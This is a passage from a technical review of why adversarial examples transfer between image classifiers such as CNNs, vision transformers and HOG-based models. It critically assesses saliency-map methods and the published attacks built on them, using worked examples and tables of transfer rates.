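If so, transfer from a CNN to a ViT could be weaker than transfer the other way, even though gradient alignment is the same in both directions. Suppose a CNN's loss has a slope of 4 along a fine pattern and 3 along a coarse one, while a ViT's loss has slopes of 0 and 3. The cosine between their gradients is 0.6. A step of length 1 along the ViT's gradient lies entirely along the coarse pattern and raises the CNN's loss by 3. A step of length 1 along the CNN's gradient has a component of only 0.6 along the coarse pattern, so it raises the ViT's loss by 1.8. The asymmetry arises because attacks computed on the CNN also exploit its weakness to the fine pattern, which the ViT doesn't share.

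Blurring the gradient removes fine patterns from a CNN's perturbations, which should make transfer to a ViT much easier if those patterns are the main obstacle. Springer and colleagues' attack blurred the gradient at every step, yet it rarely transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to a ViT. When Wei and colleagues computed attacks on ViTs, blurring the gradient weakened transfer to other ViTs and strengthened transfer to CNNs. One would expect the opposite if ViTs responded mainly to coarse patterns and CNNs also to fine ones.

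Neither result is decisive. Blurring the gradient doesn't necessarily keep sharp edges out of the finished perturbation, because taking the sign of each value afterwards can bring them back. Each attack also included other changes or lacked a matched comparison of coarse and fine perturbations. Sensitivity to fine patterns probably contributes to the difference between CNNs and ViTs but can't account for all of it. It also doesn't obviously explain why the asymmetry between ResNets and ViTs reversed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in Mahmood and colleagues' data.

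### Classifiers with hand-designed features

If different features prevent transfer, a neural network's perturbations should transfer poorly to a classifier with hand-designed features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG converts an image to greyscale, divides it into small cells, and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. It then adjusts the contrast over blocks of neighbouring cells. The gradients in its name are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of a loss.

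Hsain and colleagues computed perturbations of CIFAR-10 images on a VGG-16, extracted HOG features from the altered images, and fed them to several simple classifiers. With changes of at most 4/255, the one-step attack removed between 16.6 and 59.1 per cent of these classifiers' original accuracy, compared with 14.4 per cent for AlexNet, an ordinary CNN. They conclude that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection and that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

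The drops are hard to interpret because the main accuracies appear to be for images the classifiers had trained on. When choosing their settings, the researchers also measured accuracy on unaltered images the classifiers had not seen, and the table compares the main accuracies with this measurement for one HOG setting.

| Classifier on HOG features | Unseen images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | Training images, one-step attack | Training images, repeated steps |
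|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the three most similar training images. For an unaltered training image, one of those three is the image itself. Any change to the image can spoil that match, whether or not it affects a feature that predicts the class. After the one-step attack, this classifier was still slightly more accurate than on new, unaltered images, and the kernel support vector machine was almost as accurate. Most of their apparent vulnerability could therefore come from losing memorised answers.

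The linear support vector machine gives better evidence, because it was about equally accurate on seen and unseen images. Its accuracy fell from 42.0 to 27.4 per cent, so the perturbations damaged features it needed. But Hsain and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, and HOG depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, which noise also changes. They also used only one source network and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

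The one-step attack did more damage than repeated steps for every classifier and HOG setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that repeated steps exploit details specific to the VGG-16, while a single step damages the edges that HOG measures. Alternatively, a single step may do more damage because it moves nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, whereas repeated steps can leave some pixels closer to their original values. A comparison with random noise would help separate these explanations.

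The damage, if real, is consistent with the feature account. VGG-16 and HOG both use edges, so a perturbation that disturbs edges should affect both. The finding counts against the simpler idea that a target is safe because its design is different, since a classifier with no learned filters can still depend on some of the same patterns as a CNN.

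## What saliency maps measure and how far they can be trusted

A researcher can compute saliency maps for a CNN and a ViT and check whether they highlight different things, which is simpler than planting a cue in the data or training new networks on perturbed images. But the methods used in this debate compute quite different quantities, and some respond only weakly to what a network has learned.

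### How the methods work

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, which attacks also use. To make one, researchers usually differentiate the score S(x) that the network gives to its predicted class, rather than the loss, and mark the pixels where the derivative is large in absolute value.

The gradient can be zero even where a pixel matters. Imagine a network that sees only two pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes the score

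S(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2x₁ + x₂)

If both pixels are white, the sum is 3, but the score is capped at 1. Slightly darkening either pixel doesn't change the score, so both derivatives are zero, even though the score would be 0 if both pixels were black.

Integrated gradients, the method behind the ostrich maps in *Defense That Attacks*, avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the real image x:

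IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, both pixels have the value α along the path, so the sum is 3α and the score reaches its ceiling at α = 1/3. The derivatives are 2 and 1 before that point and 0 after it. The first pixel therefore gets 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. These add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the white image and the black one.

The result depends on the baseline. With a white baseline, both pixels would get 0, because nothing changes along the path. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets 0, so a map of the panda photograph could leave out the black patches even if the network relied on them.

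Grad-CAM uses an internal layer of a CNN instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, one for each pattern it has learned, and each grid shows where that pattern occurs. If Aᵏ is the k-th grid and Z is its number of cells, Grad-CAM computes

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, summed over all cells i, j

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The weight wₖ measures how much the pattern favours the class, so the map highlights places where patterns that favour the class are active. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the grid in a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a 32-by-32-pixel square.

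Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) uses two of them. One divides the image into 49 squares and searches for minimal sets of squares that preserve at least 90 per cent of the network's confidence when everything else is blurred. The other, iGOS++, adjusts a mask on a 28-by-28 grid to find small regions that lower the confidence when hidden and raise it when shown. The first method found between 7 and 13 such sets per image on average, depending on the network. A network can therefore recognise the same picture in several ways, which a single map does not show.

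### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map changes when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used an Inception-v3 for ImageNet and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

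Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive soon lost all correlation with the original, but the maps stayed similar when signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image appears in the map even if the gradients are noise.

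Adebayo and colleagues derived the gradient of a simple network with one convolutional layer. Each pixel's derivative depends only on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout a flat area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random. They note that a map that does not depend on the weights might still depend on the architecture. This is a serious problem for comparing architectures, because a CNN's map could differ from a ViT's before either network is trained.

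Later studies partly confirm these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test for integrated gradients on an Inception network, and the rank correlation again fell close to zero once the last layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even guided backpropagation passed on these images. It highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The result therefore depends on the images as well as the method.

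There is less evidence for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of HiT, a transformer designed to make the role of each patch easier to interpret, and found that its maps changed greatly. This suggests that HiT's maps depend on its weights, but Grad-CAM and integrated gradients may behave differently on an ordinary ViT. A map that depends on the weights can also still mark the wrong pixels.

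### Sensitive pixels and useful pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that help to identify the class. For each image, they kept the k per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, blacked out the rest, and trained a new network of the same architecture on the results. They repeated this with the k per cent of pixels with the smallest gradients and calculated

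DiffROAR = accuracy with the largest gradients − accuracy with the smallest

A random ranking of the pixels would score zero on average. For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever less than 40 per cent of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores, which rose with the size of the perturbations used in training.

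Retraining leaves some doubt, because the new network may learn from pixels that the original ignored. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which pixels determined the label. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blacking out the lines almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

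When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients can mark places where useful features appear in *other* images, which they call feature leakage. They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task, where the gradient of a very wide network with one hidden layer can be equally large at every position where the signal might have appeared.

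Feature leakage could also explain the standard DenseNet's scattered ostrich saliency map in *Defense That Attacks*. The map may highlight the background because useful features appear there in other photographs. If so, it would not show that the network used the background in this one.

Despite these results, gradients are still useful for studying attacks. Blacking out the lines doesn't test what happens when they are changed slightly in the most harmful direction. A network may ignore the lines as they are but still respond if an attacker adds faint traces of a digit there. The gradient measures sensitivity to such small changes, so it is more informative about how a network can be fooled than about how it recognises an object.

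### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often rank the same pixels differently. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks, and reports that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from it, and what replaces a hidden pixel. In the two-pixel example, the input gradient and integrated gradients differ without either being wrong, because the first describes small changes to the white image and the second describes the whole path from black to white.

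Agreement between methods may not mean much either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, considered methods with three properties: the values add up to the change in output from the baseline, a pixel that never affects the output gets zero, and the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. For a smooth model, they proved that every such method gives

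gradient × (image − baseline) + remainder

The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear. Two methods may then agree only because they make almost the same calculation, and they may share its faults, such as tracing edges. In a strongly curved network, the remainder can be large. In a smoothed version of the two-pixel example, it would account for nearly the whole result, because the gradient at the white image is close to zero.

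Saliency maps can also change when the prediction does not. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that slightly alter an image to change its saliency map without changing the predicted class. Averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the image made the maps more stable. Without such averaging, two networks' maps may differ because of details that have little to do with how either network classifies the image.

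### What a map cannot determine

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more basic limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's value depends only on its own effect.

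A pixel can have the same attribution in two networks even though a small change to it moves their scores in opposite directions. Suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness x = 0.5, and the baseline is black (x = 0). Network A's score is 2x. Network B's score rises by 3 per unit of brightness up to x = 0.4, then falls by 2 per unit. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 0.5. The attributions from a complete method add up to this difference in score, so the pixel gets a value of 1 in both networks. But a slight increase in brightness raises A's score and lowers B's.

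Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any behaviour near the image, as long as the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. They stated the result in terms of a test that uses only the map to detect some behaviour, such as sensitivity to a pixel:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of reporting it absent when it is absent. Both are worst-case values over the possible models. Random guessing also achieves a sum of 1 for the two, so the map does no better than guessing.

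Trained networks might be easier to interpret than this worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used five methods to predict how the output would respond to changes in single inputs. On the three image datasets, they changed one pixel at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and all five methods, including the plain gradient, did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, gradients sometimes did much better. These tests aren't direct evidence about adversarial perturbations, which change thousands of pixels together.

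The theorem does not cover plain gradients, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they present it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients reliably detect a model's sensitivity to a small enough change in a pixel. For larger changes, they suggest making the change and observing the output. In their example with ten pixels and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms.

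### Problems in comparing a CNN with a ViT

Even an accurate map shows where a feature is without identifying it, as the example of the panda's head showed, so it can be useless for predicting transfer. Suppose network A computes x₁ + x₂, the total brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and network B computes x₁ − x₂, the contrast between them. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their maps are identical if we ignore the signs, as many published maps do. But the gradient alignment is 0, so a small step along A's gradient leaves B's output unchanged and doesn't transfer. Conversely, the maps of two networks could highlight different parts of a zebra even if both networks use its stripes.

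Coarse maps also hide the patterns that perturbations change. One 32-by-32-pixel cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 3,072 colour values, and an attack can move each of them up or down separately. Even a cell of the 28-by-28 mask covers 192 values. A finer mask can itself work like an adversarial perturbation. As Jiang and colleagues explain, it may lower the network's confidence by breaking up the image without covering the parts that normally matter. Keeping masks coarse guards against this but removes the detail that a study of transfer needs.

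Maps may also differ because of the method used to make them. Wang and colleagues used gradient methods to study unstable maps partly because these work on many architectures, which they say methods like Grad-CAM do not. Applying Grad-CAM to a ViT requires arranging the patches in a grid and choosing a layer. If the ViT predicts the label only from the final class token, the last layer's patch outputs have no effect on the prediction, so their gradients are all zero and the map is blank. Using an earlier layer avoids this, but the comparison then depends on which layer is chosen. The grids also differ in size, with 14 by 14 cells for a ViT with 16-pixel patches and 7 by 7 for a ResNet-50.

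Masking affects some architectures more than others, although it seems more neutral because it needs only the network's output. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet picture. The transformer DeiT-S kept 70 per cent accuracy, while the CNN ResNet-50 fell to 0.1 per cent. A CNN's mask may therefore reflect both which parts of the image the network uses and how badly it handles damaged images.

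### What a valid comparison needs

The maps for both networks have to come from the same method with the same settings, including the baseline, the resolution and the treatment of signs. The method also has to suit both architectures. Repeating the comparison with a method that works differently, such as masking instead of gradients, would help rule out an artefact. Maps of untrained networks would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture alone.

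The comparison must cover many images. Jiang and colleagues used 5,000 and warn that one can find an image on which any given network follows any of the strategies they describe, so a few striking pictures can illustrate a difference without establishing it. The comparison also needs a numerical measure of how similar the maps are, because people are poor judges of whether a map reflects the network or just the edges in the picture.

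Comparing saliency maps between architectures also requires a baseline from networks that share an architecture and training recipe but start from different random weights. Suppose the maps of a CNN and a ViT have an average correlation of 0.45. If two CNNs that differ only in their starting weights reach just 0.50, and two such ViTs do no better, the architecture adds little to the difference. If both pairs reach 0.90, it may add a lot. Some variation within each pair is likely, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and a network can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that a complete ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be both faithful and stable. The training of the CNN and the ViT should also be as similar as possible, because neither saliency maps nor transfer rates can separate the effects of architecture and training.

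Finally, the researchers have to check the maps by altering the image. In an insertion test, they start with a blurred image, restore the highest-ranked pixels first, and record how quickly the network's confidence rises. If confidence rises as quickly when they restore pixels in random order, the map does not show what the network uses. This test only checks where the useful pixels are. To find out whether the CNN uses a bird's feathers and the ViT its outline, they would have to smooth the feathers while preserving the outline, then distort the outline while preserving the feathers, and compare how much confidence each network loses.

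## Saliency maps compared side by side

Papers on adversarial attacks often show several networks' saliency maps of the same image side by side. Some researchers point to similarities between the maps to explain why adversarial examples transfer, while others point to differences to explain why transfer fails. In both cases, they usually design an attack around the observation and treat its higher transfer rate as support for their explanation. Many of these papers call saliency maps "attention maps", even for CNNs without self-attention layers.

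### Three CNNs with similar maps

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps from VGG19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, three CNNs with quite different designs. The method traces contributions to a network's output for a class back, layer by layer, to the pixels. The networks' maps looked similar on three photographs. Chen and colleagues inferred that different networks share features, and that an attack on one network's map should therefore harm the others.

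To test this, they attacked the map of a ResNet-50 in several ways and tried the resulting images on seven other CNNs. They used 1,000 images and stopped every attack at the same overall perturbation size. In the table, the total of a map is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the rates are averages over the seven targets.

| What the attack on the ResNet-50 does | Average transfer rate |
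|---|---|
| Raises the ordinary classification loss | 44.1% |
| Shrinks the total of the correct class's map | 48.3% |
| Moves the correct class's map away from its original pattern | 48.2% |
| Lowers the correct class's total minus the runner-up's total | 37.8% |
| Lowers the correct class's total divided by the runner-up's total | 54.1% |
| Lowers that ratio and raises the classification loss | 57.4% |

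The last attack beat the ordinary one by 13 percentage points, but the similarity of the maps may have little to do with that gain. Only the attack that moves the map depends on where the map highlights the picture, and it gained about four points. The more successful attacks use the maps' totals, which don't change when the highlighted areas are rearranged. The result also depends heavily on the formula. Subtracting the two totals gave 37.8 per cent, while dividing them gave 54.1 per cent. If a map's total rises and falls with the score of its class, the attacks that use totals are close to ordinary attacks on the scores.

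The three networks with similar maps also differ widely in how well ordinary attacks transfer between them. Examples made on VGG19 fooled DenseNet-121 in 87.1 per cent of cases, but those made on Inception-v3 fooled it in only 32.7 per cent. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG19 in 55.5 per cent of cases. The similarity of two maps is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better from VGG19 to DenseNet-121 than the other way round. Chen and colleagues suggest that examples from VGG19 may transfer well because its maps are clearer, but they did not test this.

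### Ordinary and defended networks

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) also found similar maps among ordinary CNNs (Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152). They used class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The maps of four defended models looked different from those of the ordinary CNNs. Some defences train the network on adversarial examples from several other networks, while others clean or distort each image before classifying it.

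Dong and colleagues argued that an adversarial example is closely tied to the regions its source network uses, so it tends to fail on a defended model that uses other regions. To loosen this tie, they looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. If T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, the attack maximises

Σ w_ij · L(T_ij(x′), y), summed over all the shifts

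where the weights w_ij are smaller for larger shifts. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But a CNN responds to a slightly shifted image in almost the same way as to the original, so one can compute a single gradient, shift it, and average the shifted versions. That amounts to blurring the gradient, which is the technique that Wei and colleagues and Springer and colleagues also used.

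On 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, blurring roughly doubled the success rate of attacks computed on Inception-v3. Averaged over eight defences, the rate rose from 11.8 to 24.8 per cent for the one-step attack and from 19.7 to 41.1 per cent for an attack with random resizing. When Dong and colleagues attacked four source networks together, the success rate was 61.9 per cent with random resizing alone and 82 per cent with blurring added.

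These gains are large, but blurring seems unlikely to have achieved them by compensating for maps that highlight different parts of the picture. The filter was 15 pixels wide, so it spread each derivative by at most 7 pixels in any direction. That is less than a quarter of the width of a cell in a typical Grad-CAM map (32 pixels), and too little to move a perturbation from an animal's head to its tail.

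Smoothness is a more direct explanation for some of the defences. One is a trained denoiser and another applies JPEG compression, and both tend to remove fine patterns. A smoother perturbation should survive them better, whichever part of the picture the classifier uses.

Blurring also helped against networks without any defence. For one-step adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, a narrower filter raised the transfer rate from 36.3 to 44.9 per cent on ResNet-152 and from 49.7 to 62.0 per cent on VGG-16, but by only 1.5 points on Inception-ResNet-v2. Dong and colleagues had described the maps of Inception-v3, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as similar, so the maps did not explain why blurring helped less on Inception-ResNet-v2 than on ResNet-152.

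The gain from blurring also depended on how the perturbation was limited. When Dong and colleagues attacked the four source networks together and capped the change in each pixel, blurring raised the one-step attack's average from 21.4 to 36.0 per cent. When they capped the overall length of the perturbation instead, blurring raised the average only from 20.9 to 21.8 per cent. The networks and their maps were the same in both tests, and attacks with repeated steps still gained from blurring under the second cap, so the difference probably comes from how blurring interacts with each kind of attack.

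### A bird and a snake

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, compared several networks' saliency maps for one photograph of a bird. They made the maps with XRAI, which scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. Most of the networks focused on the bird's head, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of a shared vulnerability that allows attacks to transfer. MobileNet, a small CNN, emphasised the body, and a ViT gave more weight to the background. They suggested that these differences help to explain why transfer varies between networks.

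Both statements could be true, but together they fit almost any result, because two maps of the same bird will nearly always overlap in some places and differ in others. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the overlap or compare it with the transfer rates, and neither did *Defense That Attacks* for its ostrich maps.

They did use the idea that networks have conflicting regions of interest to improve attacks on several source networks at once. For each source, they compared its gradient g with the average gradient ḡ of the other sources. If the two pointed in opposing directions, they removed the conflicting part:

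g ← g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) · ḡ

They computed the attack on four CNNs and tested it on two other CNNs and two transformers, ViT and Swin. Removing the conflicts raised the average success rate by 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on how they combined the sources. The small gain may mean that conflicting regions are not a major obstacle, or that the gradients seldom conflicted because all four sources were CNNs.

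Attacking the four networks one after another worked slightly better than the best way of attacking them together (85.2 against 82.3 per cent). In the bird picture, the sequential strategy's map also had a larger highlighted area than the map from one of the parallel strategies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better performance partly to this larger area, though a single picture can't establish that.

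Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, emphasise the differences more. They made Grad-CAM maps for four CNNs and two transformers. For a picture of a snake, the ResNet-18 map highlighted the belly, while the Swin map highlighted the head and tail. They say that networks of the same type may also focus on different regions, but that networks of different types vary more. They hypothesised that a perturbation transfers better if it covers the regions that all the models use.

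Liu and colleagues designed their attack to make a single source network use more of the object. It divides the image into four blocks, enlarges each by a random factor of up to 1.3, rotates two of them by up to 26 degrees, and reassembles the picture. At each step, the attack averages the gradients of 20 such copies. They report higher success rates on both CNNs and transformers than with earlier attacks that transform the image.

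The idea of covering regions needs qualifying, because ordinary attacks already change nearly every pixel, in the snake's head as well as its belly. If the perturbation still fails on Swin, its changes to the head must have been in directions that hurt ResNet-18 more than Swin. A saliency map that shows only which regions a network relies on doesn't show those directions.

The transfer rates also do not follow a simple division between architectures. With random resizing, examples that Liu and colleagues made on ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 90.4 per cent of the time, ResNet-101 61.7 per cent and ViT-B 30.4 per cent. ViT-B was the hardest to fool, as they would expect. But the gap between the two CNNs was almost as large as the gap between ResNet-101 and ViT-B, and DenseNet-121 was easier to fool than ResNet-101, even though ResNet-101 is closer in design to ResNet-18.

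### Maps of adversarial images

The maps discussed so far are of ordinary photographs. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) made Grad-CAM maps of adversarial examples. They found that, for several existing attacks, the maps from the source network (Inception-v3) differed from those from the target network (Inception-v4), and argued that this inconsistency limits transfer.

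Their own attack cuts the image into four blocks, shuffles them, rotates each by up to 24 degrees, and averages the gradients of 20 such copies. This is meant to produce many different maps from one source network instead of using many source networks. The table shows the average transfer from Inception-v3 to three other ordinary CNNs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Average transfer rate |
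|---|---|
| Blurred gradient | 44.5% |
| Random resizing | 59.4% |
| Copies of different brightness | 67.2% |
| Copies mixed with other photographs | 79.0% |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks | 93.8% |

In a few other pictures, the source and target models' maps were more alike for the new attack than for the older ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that consistent maps are important for transfer. But the attack that mixes in other photographs still fooled Inception-v4 82.2 per cent of the time, so an attack can have a high transfer rate even when the maps on its adversarial images are inconsistent.

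Successful transfer could also make the saliency maps similar, in which case their similarity would not explain why the attack transferred. A saliency map is computed for the score of one class. Suppose an adversarial picture of a cat makes Inception-v3 predict "dog", but Inception-v4 still predicts "cat". If each map is computed for its own network's prediction, one shows evidence for a dog and the other evidence for a cat, so they will probably differ. If both networks predict "dog", the maps are more likely to agree.

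Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Everywhere Attack*, a study of targeted attacks, by making all the maps for the same class. In their main example, a perturbation computed on VGG16 was meant to make other CNNs classify the image as a marmoset. Grad-CAM showed VGG16's evidence for "marmoset" in one part of the image and the other networks' evidence in different parts. The attack failed on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

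Zeng and colleagues responded by trying to create marmoset patterns in many parts of the image at once. They divided the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, chose nine at random. They attacked the whole image together with nine copies, each showing only one of the chosen blocks, and used the same target label for all of them. They hoped that at least one of the resulting patterns would fall in a region the target network uses to identify a marmoset.

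They also measured the overlap of the maps over 200 images. After marking the part of each map that exceeded two-thirds of its maximum, they calculated

coverage = area marked in both maps / area marked in the target's map

| Target | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, everywhere | Transfer, ordinary | Transfer, everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.378 | 0.645 | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.383 | 0.638 | 0.5% | 15.1% |
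| Inception-v3 | 0.251 | 0.504 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The transfer rates are for targeted attacks from VGG16 on 1,000 images. Ranking the six combinations of target and attack by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by transfer rate. This is the best numerical support for the map explanation in these studies, although it involves only one source network and three targets.

However, coverage can rise without the maps becoming more alike. It is the share of the target's marked area that the source's map also marks, regardless of how much else the source marks. If the two marked areas are unrelated, a source map that marks a quarter of the picture will have an average coverage of 0.25, and one that marks half will average 0.5. In the marmoset example, the new attack gave VGG16 several highlighted areas instead of one, so some of the increase could come from a larger marked area. Zeng and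 colleagues do not compare their scores with those expected by chance.

A successful attack could also raise the coverage. Once the target network detects a marmoset in one of the planted patterns, its map for "marmoset" should highlight that pattern, as VGG16's map already does. Measuring the maps for the chosen class on the unaltered images would be a cleaner test, because the attack could not have affected them.

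The results also don't suggest that targeted transfer depends mainly on architecture. Zeng and colleagues tried six attacks from ResNet-50, a CNN, without the planted copies. All six produced the chosen label more often in Swin, a transformer, than in Inception-v3, another CNN, although the difference was tiny for the strongest attack. If networks with less similar architectures rely on less similar parts of an image, one would expect Swin to be the harder target.

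### Where the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate the kinds of comparison.

| Study | Pictures | Networks | Description of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary | Three CNNs | Similar |
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary | Three ordinary CNNs | Similar |
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary | Ordinary and defended models | Different |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary | CNNs and a ViT | Mostly similar, except MobileNet and the ViT |
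| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary | Four CNNs and two transformers | Different, especially between families |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial | Two CNNs | Different |
| Zeng and colleagues | Adversarial, for a chosen wrong class | Four CNNs | Different |

An ordinary photograph contains an object of the correct class, and the saliency maps of networks that recognise the object are likely to highlight some part of it. An image altered to be classified as a marmoset contains no visible marmoset, so there is no obvious region for all the maps to highlight. The maps of two CNNs can therefore be similar for the correct class and different for the attacker's chosen class.

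Zeng and colleagues make this distinction. They cite *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (2020), by Wu, Su and colleagues, for the claim that the important regions for the correct class tend to overlap across models. Wang and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that disrupting the maps can improve transfer. These claims are compatible, but they show how easily writers can use the literature on "attention" to argue from either agreement or disagreement between maps.

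Separating CNNs from transformers resolves a little more of the disagreement, since both studies that include transformers describe a difference between them and at least some CNNs. But Chen and colleagues call the maps of different CNNs similar, while Liu and colleagues say that even networks of the same type may focus on different regions. Both claims concern ordinary pictures and the correct class, so the distinctions above don't reconcile them.

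Part of the reason may be that the researchers used different saliency methods. Another is that there is no agreed threshold for calling two maps similar. Suppose two maps divide a picture into 49 cells, each highlights ten, and they have six in common. Two unrelated maps would share about two cells on average, so six is well above chance. But each map misses four of the ten cells that the other highlights, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the maps are similar.

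These side-by-side maps provide very little evidence about CNNs and ViTs, because they cover only a bird, a snake and a few other pictures. Of the six groups, only Zeng and colleagues reported a measure of overlap across many images, and they compared CNNs only with other CNNs. None of the six tested whether a CNN's map differs more from a ViT's than from that of a second CNN with the same design but a different random initialization.

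### How averaging can raise transfer

Attacks inspired by saliency maps do transfer better, but several of them also average many gradients. This can improve transfer even if the maps are irrelevant. Suppose the source's gradient on copy i of an image is c + sᵢ. The part c is the same for every copy and also matters to the target network, while sᵢ is peculiar to the source's response to that copy. Let c have length 1 and each sᵢ have length 3, with all of them at right angles to one another. The average of N such gradients then has a cosine with c of

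1 / √(1 + 9/N)

The cosine is 0.32 for a single gradient, 0.60 for five copies and 0.83 for twenty. The networks and their maps of the original photograph are unchanged. The attack follows the shared part more closely because the other parts largely cancel out. This works only if the networks have something in common, so the calculation is compatible with the feature account. It does not support the further claim that the attack succeeded by covering more regions of the image.

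Zhang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that this effect is large. Their plain repeated-step attack on VGG-16 had an average success rate of 36.1 per cent. Taking the gradients from a second perturbation that started as random noise raised this to 48.9 per cent, and averaging over several random starts raised it to 62.3. Neither change was meant to alter the network's saliency map. Even without them, the plain attack reached 51.6 per cent with the best settings they found. They warn that transfer is more sensitive to such basic choices than researchers had assumed, and that it can be unfair to compare attacks that average different numbers of copies.

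That warning applies to the shuffled blocks. Wang and colleagues averaged 20 copies for their own attack but used five for the attack with different brightnesses. In their tests, transfer improved as they increased the number of copies up to about 20. With five copies, their attack still beat a plain momentum attack, but that is a much weaker comparison than the one in the table.

Averaging is only part of the explanation. Among the block numbers Wang and colleagues tried, transfer was lowest when they rotated the entire image as a single block, so cutting it into a few blocks evidently helped. Transfer fell again with more than nine blocks, although this should have disrupted the saliency map even further. They attribute the decline to variation that averaging could no longer remove.

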